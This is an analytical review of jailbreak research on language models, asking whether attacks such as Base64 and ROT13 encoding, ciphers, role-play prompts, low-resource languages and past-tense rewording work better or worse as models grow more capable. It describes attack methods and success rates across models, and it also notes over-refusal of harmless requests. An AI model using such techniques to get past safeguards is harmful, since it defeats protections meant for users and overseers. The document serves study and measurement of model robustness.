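# Jailbreaks that need a capable model and jailbreaks that weaken as models improve

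## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Users began posting jailbreaks for ChatGPT soon after its release, and developers have trained their models against them ever since. More capable models resist some jailbreaks better, but not all. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested the same jailbreaks on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 was better at resisting role-play prompts, which ask the model to speak as a character without scruples. It was worse at resisting encoded requests, which hide the harmful question in a cipher or some other code that the model has to decode.

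Researchers have since tested many more models and kinds of jailbreak, but they still disagree about whether any single law links a model's scale to its vulnerability. Much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by "success" and "scale".

### The basic terms

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The model picks up most of its skills at this stage, including some that nobody set out to teach, such as reading Base64, a standard way of writing data in plain characters. Safety training comes afterwards and covers a much narrower range of text. People or other models rate the model's replies, and further training pushes it towards the replies they prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. Wei and colleagues attribute some jailbreaks to mismatched generalization, meaning that a model's skills extend to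 kinds of input that its safety training does not.

A model can also learn a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which is called in-context learning. The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how many examples fit. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) used in-context learning to teach models invented codes. Their prompts ran to roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens (word pieces), so the attack could not work on a model whose window was too short to hold them, however capable the model was in other ways.

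A low-resource language is one with little text for a model to learn from. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) count a language as low-resource if it has at most a small set of labeled data, meaning text that people have annotated for training. About 94% of the world's languages, with some 1.2 billion speakers, fit this definition. The four they tested were Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani.

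### Attacks that gain and attacks that fade

Jailbreaks fall into two groups by how their success changes as models become more capable. A weakening attack succeeds less often on stronger or newer models than on weaker or older ones. Other attacks succeed more often on stronger models, and the usual suspicion is that weaker models lack a skill the attack needs. An attack that fails on weaker models for that reason is capability-gated.

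It is easier to observe whether a jailbreak's success rate rises or falls as models improve than to find out why. The rate may fall because stronger models recognize the trick, or because the developer happened to train against that particular prompt. It may rise because stronger models can understand a request that weaker ones could not, or because their safety training was less thorough. The same jailbreak may also succeed more often over one range of models and less often over the next.

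### Refused, answered, unclear

Wei and colleagues labeled every reply by hand. They first checked whether the model had refused to engage with the harmful content. If it had not, they labeled the reply an answer if it was both harmful and on topic, and unclear otherwise. Unclear replies include those from models that could not read the prompt and those that missed its point. For example, one model recommended websites for unlicensed fonts when asked, in a letter-substitution cipher, for websites selling unlicensed guns.

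For most jailbreaks the unclear pile is small. For encoded and translated requests it can be the largest of the three, and there it matters more than the other two. A refusal suggests that safety training did its job. Gibberish suggests that the model never got as far as the request, and a better model might read the same request and answer it. If a model answers only what it has understood, then:

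*success rate = share of requests understood × compliance given understanding*

Compliance given understanding is the share of understood harmful requests that a model answers. For encoded requests, the decoding rate (the share of encoded texts a model reads correctly) can stand in for the share understood. Suppose two models each answer 10% of encoded harmful requests. Model A decodes only 10% of them and answers every one it decodes, while Model B decodes them all and refuses 90%. Better decoding would make A far more dangerous but leave B unchanged.

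*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) takes this kind of separation further by fitting a statistical model to 1.9 million replies from 61 model configurations in ten languages. It separately estimates how robust each model is, how hard each prompt is, how much difficulty each language adds in general, and how much extra difficulty a particular prompt adds in a particular language. A plain success rate combines all four.

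Researchers disagree on how to score a confused reply. Yong and colleagues used the three labels from *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, but they counted a reply that the model does not understand the language as a refusal, reasoning that it works as an implicit safety mechanism. Under the rule in *Jailbroken*, that reply would be unclear, so the same weak model could look safe in one study but not in the other.

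A simple way to check whether a model understands an attack's format is to send a harmless question through the same attack. Wei and colleagues did this with a single question, whose answer was "unicorn". A model that cannot answer it has probably not understood the format. The check is rough, because Anthropic's Claude v1.3 failed it in Base64 but still answered 38% of the harmful requests sent that way. The same model also refused the harmless question outright under some role-play prompts, which suggests excessive caution rather than a lack of ability.

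*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) measures whether models understand rewritten harmful requests without having them write a reply. The study covers ten open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and three forms of rewriting, including Arabizi, which is Arabic in Latin letters. Each model saw a rewritten request with four possible meanings, and Bin Safi recorded which meaning it rated most probable. One model, Qwen3-4B, picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabizi requests. When asked to respond to Arabizi requests, it refused only 5%, compared with 94% in ordinary Arabic script.

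The missing refusals did not become harmful answers. Averaged over the ten models, 64.2% of replies to Arabizi requests were off topic, 25.4% were refusals, 5.0% were on topic, and the rest were unusable. When Bin Safi had five of the models decode the request and then respond to the decoded text, refusals rose in eleven of fifteen combinations of model and script. The word "understood" therefore needs care too, because a model may be able to recover a request's meaning when told to and still not use it in an ordinary reply.

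A refusal doesn't prove that the model understood the request, either. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested multimodal assistants and found that they refused 50.2% of the requests they had understood and 24.4% of those they had not.

### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a jailbreak gets a model to answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) calculates it by dividing the number of violating replies by the number of replies scored. It compares the result with a baseline, the share of replies to the same requests that are violating when no attack is used, because some models answer a few harmful requests even then.

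Studies differ on what counts as answering a harmful request. The loosest scoring methods count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Wei and colleagues required a harmful, on-topic reply but did not grade its quality or accuracy. Huang and colleagues counted only replies that were helpful, detailed and specific, and they removed false positives by hand. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful replies as successes where it uses a yes-or-no score.

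Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a score around usefulness. A grading model judges whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0) and how specific and convincing it is (each rescaled to run from 0 to 1). The score is then:

*(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2*

A refusal and a compliant but nonsensical reply both score zero. Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the replies 0.48 too high on average, while their own grader was off by 0.01.

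Phrase matching and a grader can give very different success rates for translated requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into four low-resource languages and sent them to three open models. Phrase matching scored this attack at 96.0% success, the highest of the eight attacks they tried. A grader following the StrongREJECT instructions scored it at 2.7%, the lowest. Of the 50 replies they read from one model, Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English. All three models are small (7 to 8 billion parameters), so the 2.7% is a poor guide to what a large current model would do with the same requests.

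The choice of score can also reverse a trend with size. Bin Safi's results for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, on harmful requests in Arabizi, come out like this (rounded):

| Model | Refused | Any reply except a refusal | On-topic reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24% | 76% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 26% | 14% |

The largest of the three models is the safest if every reply except a refusal counts as a success, but the most vulnerable if only on-topic replies count. The smaller models write a lot of irrelevant text, which phrase matching counts as harmful. The on-topic column is also flawed because it includes harmless warnings. A second judge found specific, usable harm in only 4.0% of the 27B model's replies, which was still the highest figure for Arabizi among the ten models.

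A stronger model tends to write better answers to everything, so its usefulness score can rise even if it is no more willing to help. The jailbreak may also make the answer worse, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. Souly and colleagues put ordinary exam questions through 37 jailbreaks and found that the ones best at preventing refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's marks the most.

### One attempt or many

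If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which *p* is 1% and ninety attempts raise that chance to about 60%, although the attack itself is no better.

Published comparisons have mixed the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison between an attack with a reported success rate of 89% and another with 31%. The first attack had 392 replies per request to choose from, while the second had only one. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. The model answered 83% of the requests at least once. An earlier team that sent each request once had reported 31%. Many of the requests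 were hardly harmful, which probably inflates both figures.

Trying several different attacks and keeping the best has the same effect as repetition. The "adaptive" attack in *Jailbroken* succeeds if any one of 28 jailbreaks does, and Yong and colleagues report a combined rate that counts a request as a success if any of their four low-resource languages works. The number of tries can also differ between models. In one of their tests, Huang and colleagues allowed 9 tries per request against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47 against GPT-4o mini, so the two models' headline rates from that test are not directly comparable.

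Even with the same rule and budget, scoring errors can create a false difference between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each answer half of all harmful requests, and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both. Because the scorer makes a different mix of mistakes on each model, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also give a real example, in which two scorers often mistook a distinctive kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Comparisons between old and new models run this risk because the style of replies changes between generations.

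### Four things called scale

Writers on jailbreaks use "scale" for at least four quantities:

- **Parameter count** is the number of weights in the model.
- **Capability** is how well the model does on ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues measure it with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
- **Release date** often stands in for both of these when a developer keeps the size of its models secret.
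- **The amount of safety training** is the hardest of the four to find out, because developers publish little about it.

Newer models are usually larger and more capable. GPT-4, for example, is larger and more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI announced it two weeks later. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so its safety training was different as well. Any of these differences could explain why a jailbreak works on one model and fails on the other.

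A model can change while its name stays the same. Yong and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-4 than Wei and colleagues had, and Base64 worked for only 0.19% of requests. Yong's team suspected that OpenAI had since added protection against Base64.

Comparing sizes within one model family, such as the three Gemma 3 models above, removes some of the confounding, because the models share a release date and have usually had much the same safety training. The comparison still cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of capability, since the two vary together. Outsiders can also seldom check that the safety training was the same. Even if it was, the same examples may teach a large model a general rule and a small one little more than a list of suspicious words.

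Family names can also mislead. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B come from different releases, though they sound like two sizes of one model. In Bin Safi's tests, the smaller one refused 88% of harmful requests in leetspeak (English with some letters swapped for digits), and the larger one refused 46%.

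## Why more skill can help or hinder an attack

Explaining why an attack gets stronger or weaker as models improve requires an account of how jailbreaks work. *Jailbroken*, by Wei and colleagues, traces jailbreaks to two faults in how developers train models, and many later papers start from this account.

### Two ways safety training fails

Developers train chat models to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that the model can refuse only by doing something the rest of its training strongly discourages. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives". One of their attacks asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model complies because the instruction looks harmless and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Text that begins this way hardly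 ever goes on to refuse, so the model continues into the harmful answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by altering their attacks. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of 32 requests when the prompt used the cheerful opening, and to two when a plain greeting replaced it. Another attack, which forbids the usual wording of refusals, drew eight harmful answers, but none when its rules were reversed. The counts are small, but they suggest that the particular instructions matter, not just the clutter around the request. Role-play prompts work in a similar way, by giving the model many directions for playing a character.

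The other fault is the mismatched generalization described earlier. A large model can follow instructions in Base64, but its safety training probably included no text that unnatural, so it was never trained to refuse requests written that way. Wei and colleagues also exploited this fault to get harmful answers by asking for unusual output formats and by surrounding the request with unrelated ones. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their training data private, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

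### Why scaling alone might not be enough

Wei and colleagues argue that making models bigger will fix neither fault. They attribute competing objectives to what training rewards. The training objective of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built, included a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model and a term for continuing to predict pretraining text well. Safety training therefore had to balance refusals against other goals, and a larger model trained on the same objective would have the same conflict. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers may have to build human values into pretraining to avoid it.

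This argument shows that the conflict will persist, but not that larger models will handle it equally badly. In the same experiments, the success rate of one role-play prompt fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50% on GPT-4. The problem is still far from fixed, but the argument from training objectives doesn't explain such a large improvement.

Scaling could make mismatched generalization worse. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64, but GPT-4 could, and it had fewer safeguards there than in plain English. GPT-4 struggled with ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and 62% of its replies to harmful requests in that cipher were unclear. Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13. Each new skill adds a kind of input that developers have to safeguard, and because attackers can combine skills, the number of combinations grows much faster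 than the number of skills.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was only partly skilled at decoding ROT13. It decoded a sentence about an Instagram story perfectly, but in a less predictable sentence it turned "Copyright Users" into "Prophetic Users". If a model garbled a harmful request that badly, its answer might be useless even if the model didn't refuse.

Wei and colleagues conclude that developers need safety-capability parity, meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A safeguard that cannot read Base64 cannot detect a harmful request written in it, and human labelers may struggle with such messages too. *SoK* (2025), a security comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, similarly concluded that alignment has to scale in proportion to model size. Parity is a sensible but vague goal, because Wei and colleagues give no measure for comparing a safeguard's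 sophistication with a skill's.

### Understanding, compliance and competence

The two faults are easier to compare in a simple model, which adds a term for quality to the earlier formula:

*rate of competent harmful answers = U × C × Q*

U is the share of harmful requests the model understands, C is the share of those requests it complies with, and Q is the competence of the resulting answers, from 0 to 1. A study that scores answers only as harmful or not effectively sets Q to 1. Competing objectives raise C. In mismatched generalization, the model has learned to understand a new kind of input, which extends U to that input, but C is still high there.

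Call the rate R and let a prime mark its change with a small gain in capability. The proportional change in a product is the sum of the proportional changes in its factors:

*R′/R = U′/U + C′/C + Q′/Q*

If U and Q grow while C falls, R rises only as long as

*U′/U + Q′/Q > −C′/C*

An attack gains from capability only while the combined proportional growth of understanding (U) and competence (Q) exceeds the proportional fall in compliance (C). For a large jump between two models, the product of U and Q must grow by a larger factor than C shrinks by.

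U and Q cannot exceed 1, so their growth must eventually stop, after which the trend depends only on C. The table below gives an example with invented numbers and Q held at 1.

| Capability level | U | C | Attack A: U × C | Attack B: same C, U always 0.99 | Attack C: same U, C always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
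| 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

Attack A might be a cipher. Between levels 2 and 3, understanding grows 2.7-fold while compliance falls by a factor of only 1.3, so success doubles. Between levels 3 and 4, understanding can grow only a little more and compliance halves, so success drops. The weakest and strongest models both answer about 5% of requests, the weakest because it can't read them and the strongest because it refuses.

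Attack B might be a role-play prompt in plain English. Even the weakest model can read it, so the attack only weakens as compliance falls, exactly as compliance does for Attack A. Attack C is another cipher, but models never get better at refusing it, so its success rate rises and then levels off. Someone who tested only the first three models would find Attacks A and C hard to tell apart and could not know which was about to weaken.

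*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about U and Q. The Anthropic researchers put multiple-choice science questions through 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, and measured how much each one reduced accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, lost only 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. Much of the difference came from decoding. In the transcripts for one set of hard science questions, decoding success correlated strongly with getting the task right (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers only slightly reduced the accuracy of models above Haiku.

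These accuracy figures combine U and Q, since a model can get a question wrong either by misreading it or by reasoning badly. Haiku kept about 67% of its normal accuracy and Opus about 92%, which is 1.4 times as much. If harmful requests behaved the same way, C would have to fall by more than a quarter between the two models to keep the average attack from working better on Opus. This rough calculation probably favors the attacker, because Zhu and colleagues kept the best of ten prompting strategies for each jailbreak. The experiment didn't measure C, because it tested what the models could do under a jailbreak, not how willing they were to do harm.

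*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found a similar loss of quality in harmful answers. Attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages scored lower on StrongREJECT, the usefulness score described earlier, than their refusal rates would suggest. These formats probably make the answers worse. If so, the attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at the ciphers and languages.

### Three readings of the same results

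If encoded requests succeed more often on a newer model and role-play prompts succeed less often, researchers can interpret the pattern in at least three ways, which lead to different forecasts.

One reading is that there are two real kinds of attack, and whether an attack gains or fades as models improve depends on the attack itself. Encoded requests exploit skills that safety training hasn't reached, while role-play prompts exploit a conflict that stronger models handle better. If so, attacks that need a capable model should behave like Attack C, with a success rate that rises until every strong model understands them and then stays high. The same attacks should also fall into the same groups whichever developer's models a researcher tests.

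Every attack may become more effective and then less effective as models improve, with attacks that require more skill from the model peaking later. Role-play would then seem only to weaken because even the weakest chatbots that researchers test can already understand it. If so, role-play should fail on a weak enough model, and ciphers that work today should fail on a strong enough one, even without training against those ciphers.

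Research on tasks that larger models do worse provides a precedent for this pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) suggests that some of these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither and guess, larger ones do the distractor and get the real task wrong, and still larger ones might manage the real task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) retested eleven inverse-scaling tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. Performance fell with size and then recovered on six tasks, but kept getting worse on four. For a jailbreak, the distractor would be following the disguised instruction, and the real task would be noticing the harm and refusing. If correct behavior followed the same U-shaped curve, attack success would rise with model size and then fall. But the distractor explanation is a hypothesis that neither paper tested directly,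 and the four tasks that never recovered suggest that attack success may not fall again for every jailbreak.

In some jailbreak results, attack success rises and then falls as models get larger. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, found that it peaked at 14 billion parameters among Qwen2.5 models, 9 billion among Qwen3.5 and 12 billion among Gemma. They suggest that size affects both how well a model parses a complicated attack and how well it infers malicious intent, which are close to the U and C of the simple model. They did not test this explanation, and they warn against reading the peaks as a capacity threshold. They also optimized attacks separately for each open model, so their curves don't show how one fixed prompt performs across model sizes.

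A third explanation is that an attack's success depends on whether the developer's safety data included anything like it, not on the model's capability. On this account, newer models resist role-play because developers have seen a great deal of it, but fall for a new cipher because nobody has trained them on it. If so, changing the safety data should change the success rate even when the underlying model stays the same, and a more capable model should do no better against an unfamiliar trick.

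Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the first of those predictions. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, showed, rewording a harmful request as a question about the past was often enough to get an answer. With 20 attempts per request, the trick worked on 74% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then fine-tuned (further trained) that model on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests, and tested it on different harmful requests:

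| Share of refusals in the added training | Success of past-tense requests | Refusals of borderline but harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A small amount of the right data removed most of the weakness without making the model larger. Larger amounts removed nearly all of it but made the model refuse many harmless requests, so lower attack success did not always mean better judgment.

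Their comparison between models also supports the coverage explanation. GPT-4o did somewhat worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo against the new past-tense attack, answering 88% of requests, even though the past tense requires no special skill. It did far better against an older, known attack that appends a machine-optimized string of characters to the request. Under a different judge, that attack succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. *PAST2HARM* (2026) also attributes the weakness to past-tense attacks to safety data made up mostly of present-tense requests, and predicts the same weakness in any model trained on similarly skewed data.

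Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack they tried on it failed. But for each of their 32 curated requests, at least one of their other attacks succeeded.

Still, capability probably matters, because it affects how much robustness a model gains from a given set of safety examples. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On the spam task, a 6.7-billion-parameter model was easier to fool than one about a fiftieth of its size. When the researchers trained the models on examples of attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness. The larger models also resisted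 attacks better when the attacking text moved to a slightly different place in the prompt, although no model reliably resisted them when the text moved to the very beginning. Classifying spam differs from refusing harmful requests, but the result suggests that capability and the coverage of safety training each increase the other's effect.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise point out that coverage depends on more than whether a model saw the same words in training. They found that refusal training fails to carry over to another tense, although earlier studies found that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. They suspect that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but represent past and present differently. If they are right, it would be hard to tell what a set of training examples covers by reading it.

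The most informative experiment would test a format that no developer has trained against on models that differ in capability but have had the same safety training. If the strongest models understood the requests and refused them, that would support the single curve. If they understood and answered, both of the other explanations would remain possible. Adding a few refusals in the new format to the training data could then separate those two, since a quick drop in the attack's success would suggest that safety training hadn't covered the format. This experiment is hard to run on commercial models because developers change the safety data with each release.

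### Where the simple model breaks down

Multiplying U by C is safe as long as C is measured on the same encoded requests. The result may be wrong if researchers measure refusals in plain English and assume that the same C applies once a model has decoded a cipher, because decoding might itself weaken the model's judgment. Huang and colleagues give this explanation for some of their results with invented codes.

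Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, make a similar argument about prompts that combine several demands. They attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with 70 harmful prompts in seven categories. One device alone succeeded 14.3% of the time and all three together succeeded 71.4% of the time. Shida and colleagues attribute the rise to an overloaded reasoning process, but one pair of devices did just as well as all three, which fits poorly with the idea that each extra load makes the model less safe. They also did not measure load separately. Their devices supplied excuses for answering as well as extra work, and the combination may have worked simply because it was unfamiliar to the model, which would be ordinary mismatched generalization.

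C can also change without any strain, because it depends on which requests a model decodes. A weak model may decode only short, predictable requests in a cipher. If those happen to be the blunt ones that models usually refuse, its C will be low. A stronger model that also decodes subtler requests could then have a higher C, even if it responds to each request the same way the weak model would if it understood it. To rule this out, a study would have to compare compliance on requests that both models understood.

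Many-shot prompting fits this model less well. It fills a long prompt with dozens or hundreds of examples of the wanted behavior, usually in plain language, so U can be close to 1 from the start. The attack relies on in-context learning, in which the language model continues the pattern of answering harmful questions. A model that learns better from examples may therefore comply more often, which would make C rise with capability. Howe and colleagues note that attacks of this kind are often more successful on larger models with longer context windows. Better instruction-following could also raise C in attacks based on competing objectives, because the model may follow the attacker's instructions more faithfully too. The condition for a rising success rate still holds, but we can't assume that C always falls as models improve.

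### The case that capable models judge better

More skill may also help a model resist attacks. A more capable model can identify a request's purpose and apply a written rule to a case it has never seen, so safety training wouldn't have to cover every way of disguising a harmful request. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found a negative correlation between a target model's capability and attack success, which is at least compatible with this argument.

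OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which a user sends the o1 model a request, encoded in ROT13, for an untraceable way to pay for something. The model decodes the message in its written reasoning, concludes that the user is trying to get around the rules, and refuses. A later OpenAI model could follow the cipher, as Wei and colleagues had expected, but in this case the extra skill helped it refuse, so U went up and C went down.

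One chosen example can't establish a success rate, and o1 differed from earlier models in more than capability. OpenAI had taught o1 the text of the company's safety rules and trained it to reason about them before answering. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that scaling *alone* is insufficient. It looks like safety-capability parity in practice, with the model checking a request using the same decoding skill it would need to answer it.

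Reasoning did not protect the o1 models from requests phrased in the past tense, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got o1-preview to answer 78% of harmful requests, again with 20 attempts each. In summaries of its reasoning, the model sometimes acknowledged that a request might be harmful, then answered anyway because the question was about history. Many of the answers were less useful to an attacker than the 78% figure suggests, and a stricter judge put the rate at 50%.

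It is also somewhat unclear how much judging happens in the visible reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open reasoning models with up to about 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier that used a model's internal state at the very start of its reasoning could predict, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would refuse or comply. After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Turning reasoning on did not consistently make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three of the four complied more with both kinds of request, and the fourth refused more of both.

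That suggests a careful-looking chain of reasoning is weak evidence of careful judgment. The model may still have judged well, because it has read the whole prompt before its reasoning begins and may have recognized the harm by then. Ciphers could be an exception, because a model that has to decode a message letter by letter can hardly judge the request first. Visible reasoning may therefore matter more for encoded requests than for those in plain English.

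## The same encoded requests on successive models

The most direct way to see whether an attack works better or worse as models improve is to send the same prompts to an older and a newer model, as Wei and colleagues did in the spring of 2023. The models they tested have since been replaced, so their figures are out of date, but many later studies start from them.

### Two trends in one experiment

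Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from the developers' safety testing, 16 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's data. They tried each one with about 30 attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with randomness in the replies turned off. Without an attack, each OpenAI model answered one request and Claude answered none.

The table gives the share of requests each model answered, with the share of unclear replies in brackets. AIM and Evil Confidant are role-play prompts that users shared on a public website.

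| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 3% (91%) | 34% (0%) | 38% (6%) |
| Base64 plus several other tricks | 3% (97%) | 94% (3%) | 81% (12%) |
| ROT13 | 6% (75%) | 16% (62%) | 3% (91%) |
| AIM | 97% (0%) | 75% (6%) | 0% (0%) |
| Evil Confidant | 66% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Asking for an encyclopedia article | 3% (0%) | 38% (16%) | 0% (0%) |

Of 32 Base64 requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one and GPT-4 answered eleven. The difference seems to come mostly from reading ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 29 of the requests, and it also failed the harmless "unicorn" question in Base64, which GPT-4 got right. Excluding unclear replies, both models answered about a third of the requests (one of three for GPT-3.5 Turbo and eleven of 32 for GPT-4). Three replies are far too few to measure GPT-3.5 Turbo's compliance, but the figures are consistent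 with understanding (U) rising sharply between the two models while compliance (C) hardly changed.

When requests were in Base64 but the model could reply in plain text, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of them. It could not answer the harmless question in that format, so it was probably refusing some requests it had not understood. GPT-4 answered only 9% of the requests in this variant, compared with 34% when it also had to reply in Base64. The attack seems to have needed a model that could write Base64 as well as read it.

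All the role-play prompts did worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Evil Confidant did not work at all on GPT-4 when sent as a user's message. When Wei and colleagues moved the same instructions into the system prompt, which holds a developer's instructions to the model, GPT-4 still answered 53% of requests, compared with 88% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4's resistance therefore depended on where the instructions appeared. That looks more like the result of training against a familiar kind of message than a general ability to recognize the trick, although GPT-4 may also give more weight to system prompts.

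Claude v1.3 was about as vulnerable as GPT-4 to Base64 but resisted AIM completely, probably because it was trained against harmful role-play. However, in the full results from Wei and colleagues, it gave three answers to a prompt that combined role-play with a request for a rant.

The last row of the table fits neither trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo could use the encyclopedia format, since it answered the harmless question that way, but it refused 97% of the harmful requests. GPT-4 answered 38% of them. An attack can therefore work better on a later model without being capability-gated.

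### Base64 after the spring of 2023

When Yong and colleagues sent 520 requests in Base64 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it answered one (0.19%), compared with five in plain English. AIM still worked for 56% of the same requests. GPT-4 probably did not lose the ability to read Base64 within a few months, which supports their suspicion that OpenAI had added protection. Some of the drop from Wei's team's result may be because that team used different requests.

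A year later, *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o on 50 harmful requests encoded in Base64. GPT-4o decoded all of them but usually refused, answering only 10%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, decoded fewer (86%) but answered more (46%).

The results for ROT13 were different. GPT-4o decoded 98% of the ROT13 requests and answered 24%. The original GPT-4 gave only twelve clear replies to 32 such requests, and five of those were answers. GPT-4o complied with a smaller share of the requests it decoded (about 24%, compared with 42%), but it decoded so many more that the jailbreak succeeded more often overall (24%, compared with 16%). The simple model predicts this result when understanding grows faster than compliance falls, although twelve replies are a weak basis for the comparison.

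The Base64 figures for OpenAI's models (34%, then 0.19%, then 10%) should not be read as a trend, because the studies used different methods. Wei et al. and Yong et al. labeled replies by hand, while Handa et al. used GPT-4o mini as the judge and added a sentence to each prompt to nudge the model towards a harmful answer. These differences could account for the entire apparent rise from 0.19% to 10%. The added sentence may also explain why the judge marked 16% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to Base64 requests as unsafe, although that model decoded none of the requests.

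Base64 attacks still sometimes worked on open models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a test on 150 harmful requests, counting a reply as harmful if it scored above 0.3 on StrongREJECT. The attack succeeded on about 21% of requests to Qwen2.5-14B and 18% to Qwen2.5-32B, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the open models in the study could decode ROT13, so that attack did not work on them.

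Old jailbreaks in their standard form have almost stopped working on the strongest commercial models of 2026. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) put 7,826 harmful requests through six fixed formats, including Base64, simple ciphers, role-play and encyclopedia articles. Out of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Claude Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the reply was harmful, a strict test. The totals pool all six formats, so they don't show which ones produced the successes, but they are low enough that neither encoded requests nor role-play can have worked often, whatever their earlier trends.

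### CipherChat and SelfCipher

The best-known evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable to ciphers comes from Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with the June 2023 version of GPT-4 using a method called CipherChat. Each prompt explains a code, gives three encoded examples of harmful exchanges and tells the model to converse in the code. The researchers then send an encoded request and decode the reply with a program.

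Yuan and colleagues used 199 requests in each of eleven areas, such as crime, insults and mental health, in both English and Chinese. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were unsafe, and a hand check found about 96% of its verdicts on the crime requests accurate. Among real codes, ASCII, which represents each character as a number, worked best in English. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe replies to an average of 23.7% of ASCII requests across the eleven areas, and GPT-4 to 72.1%.

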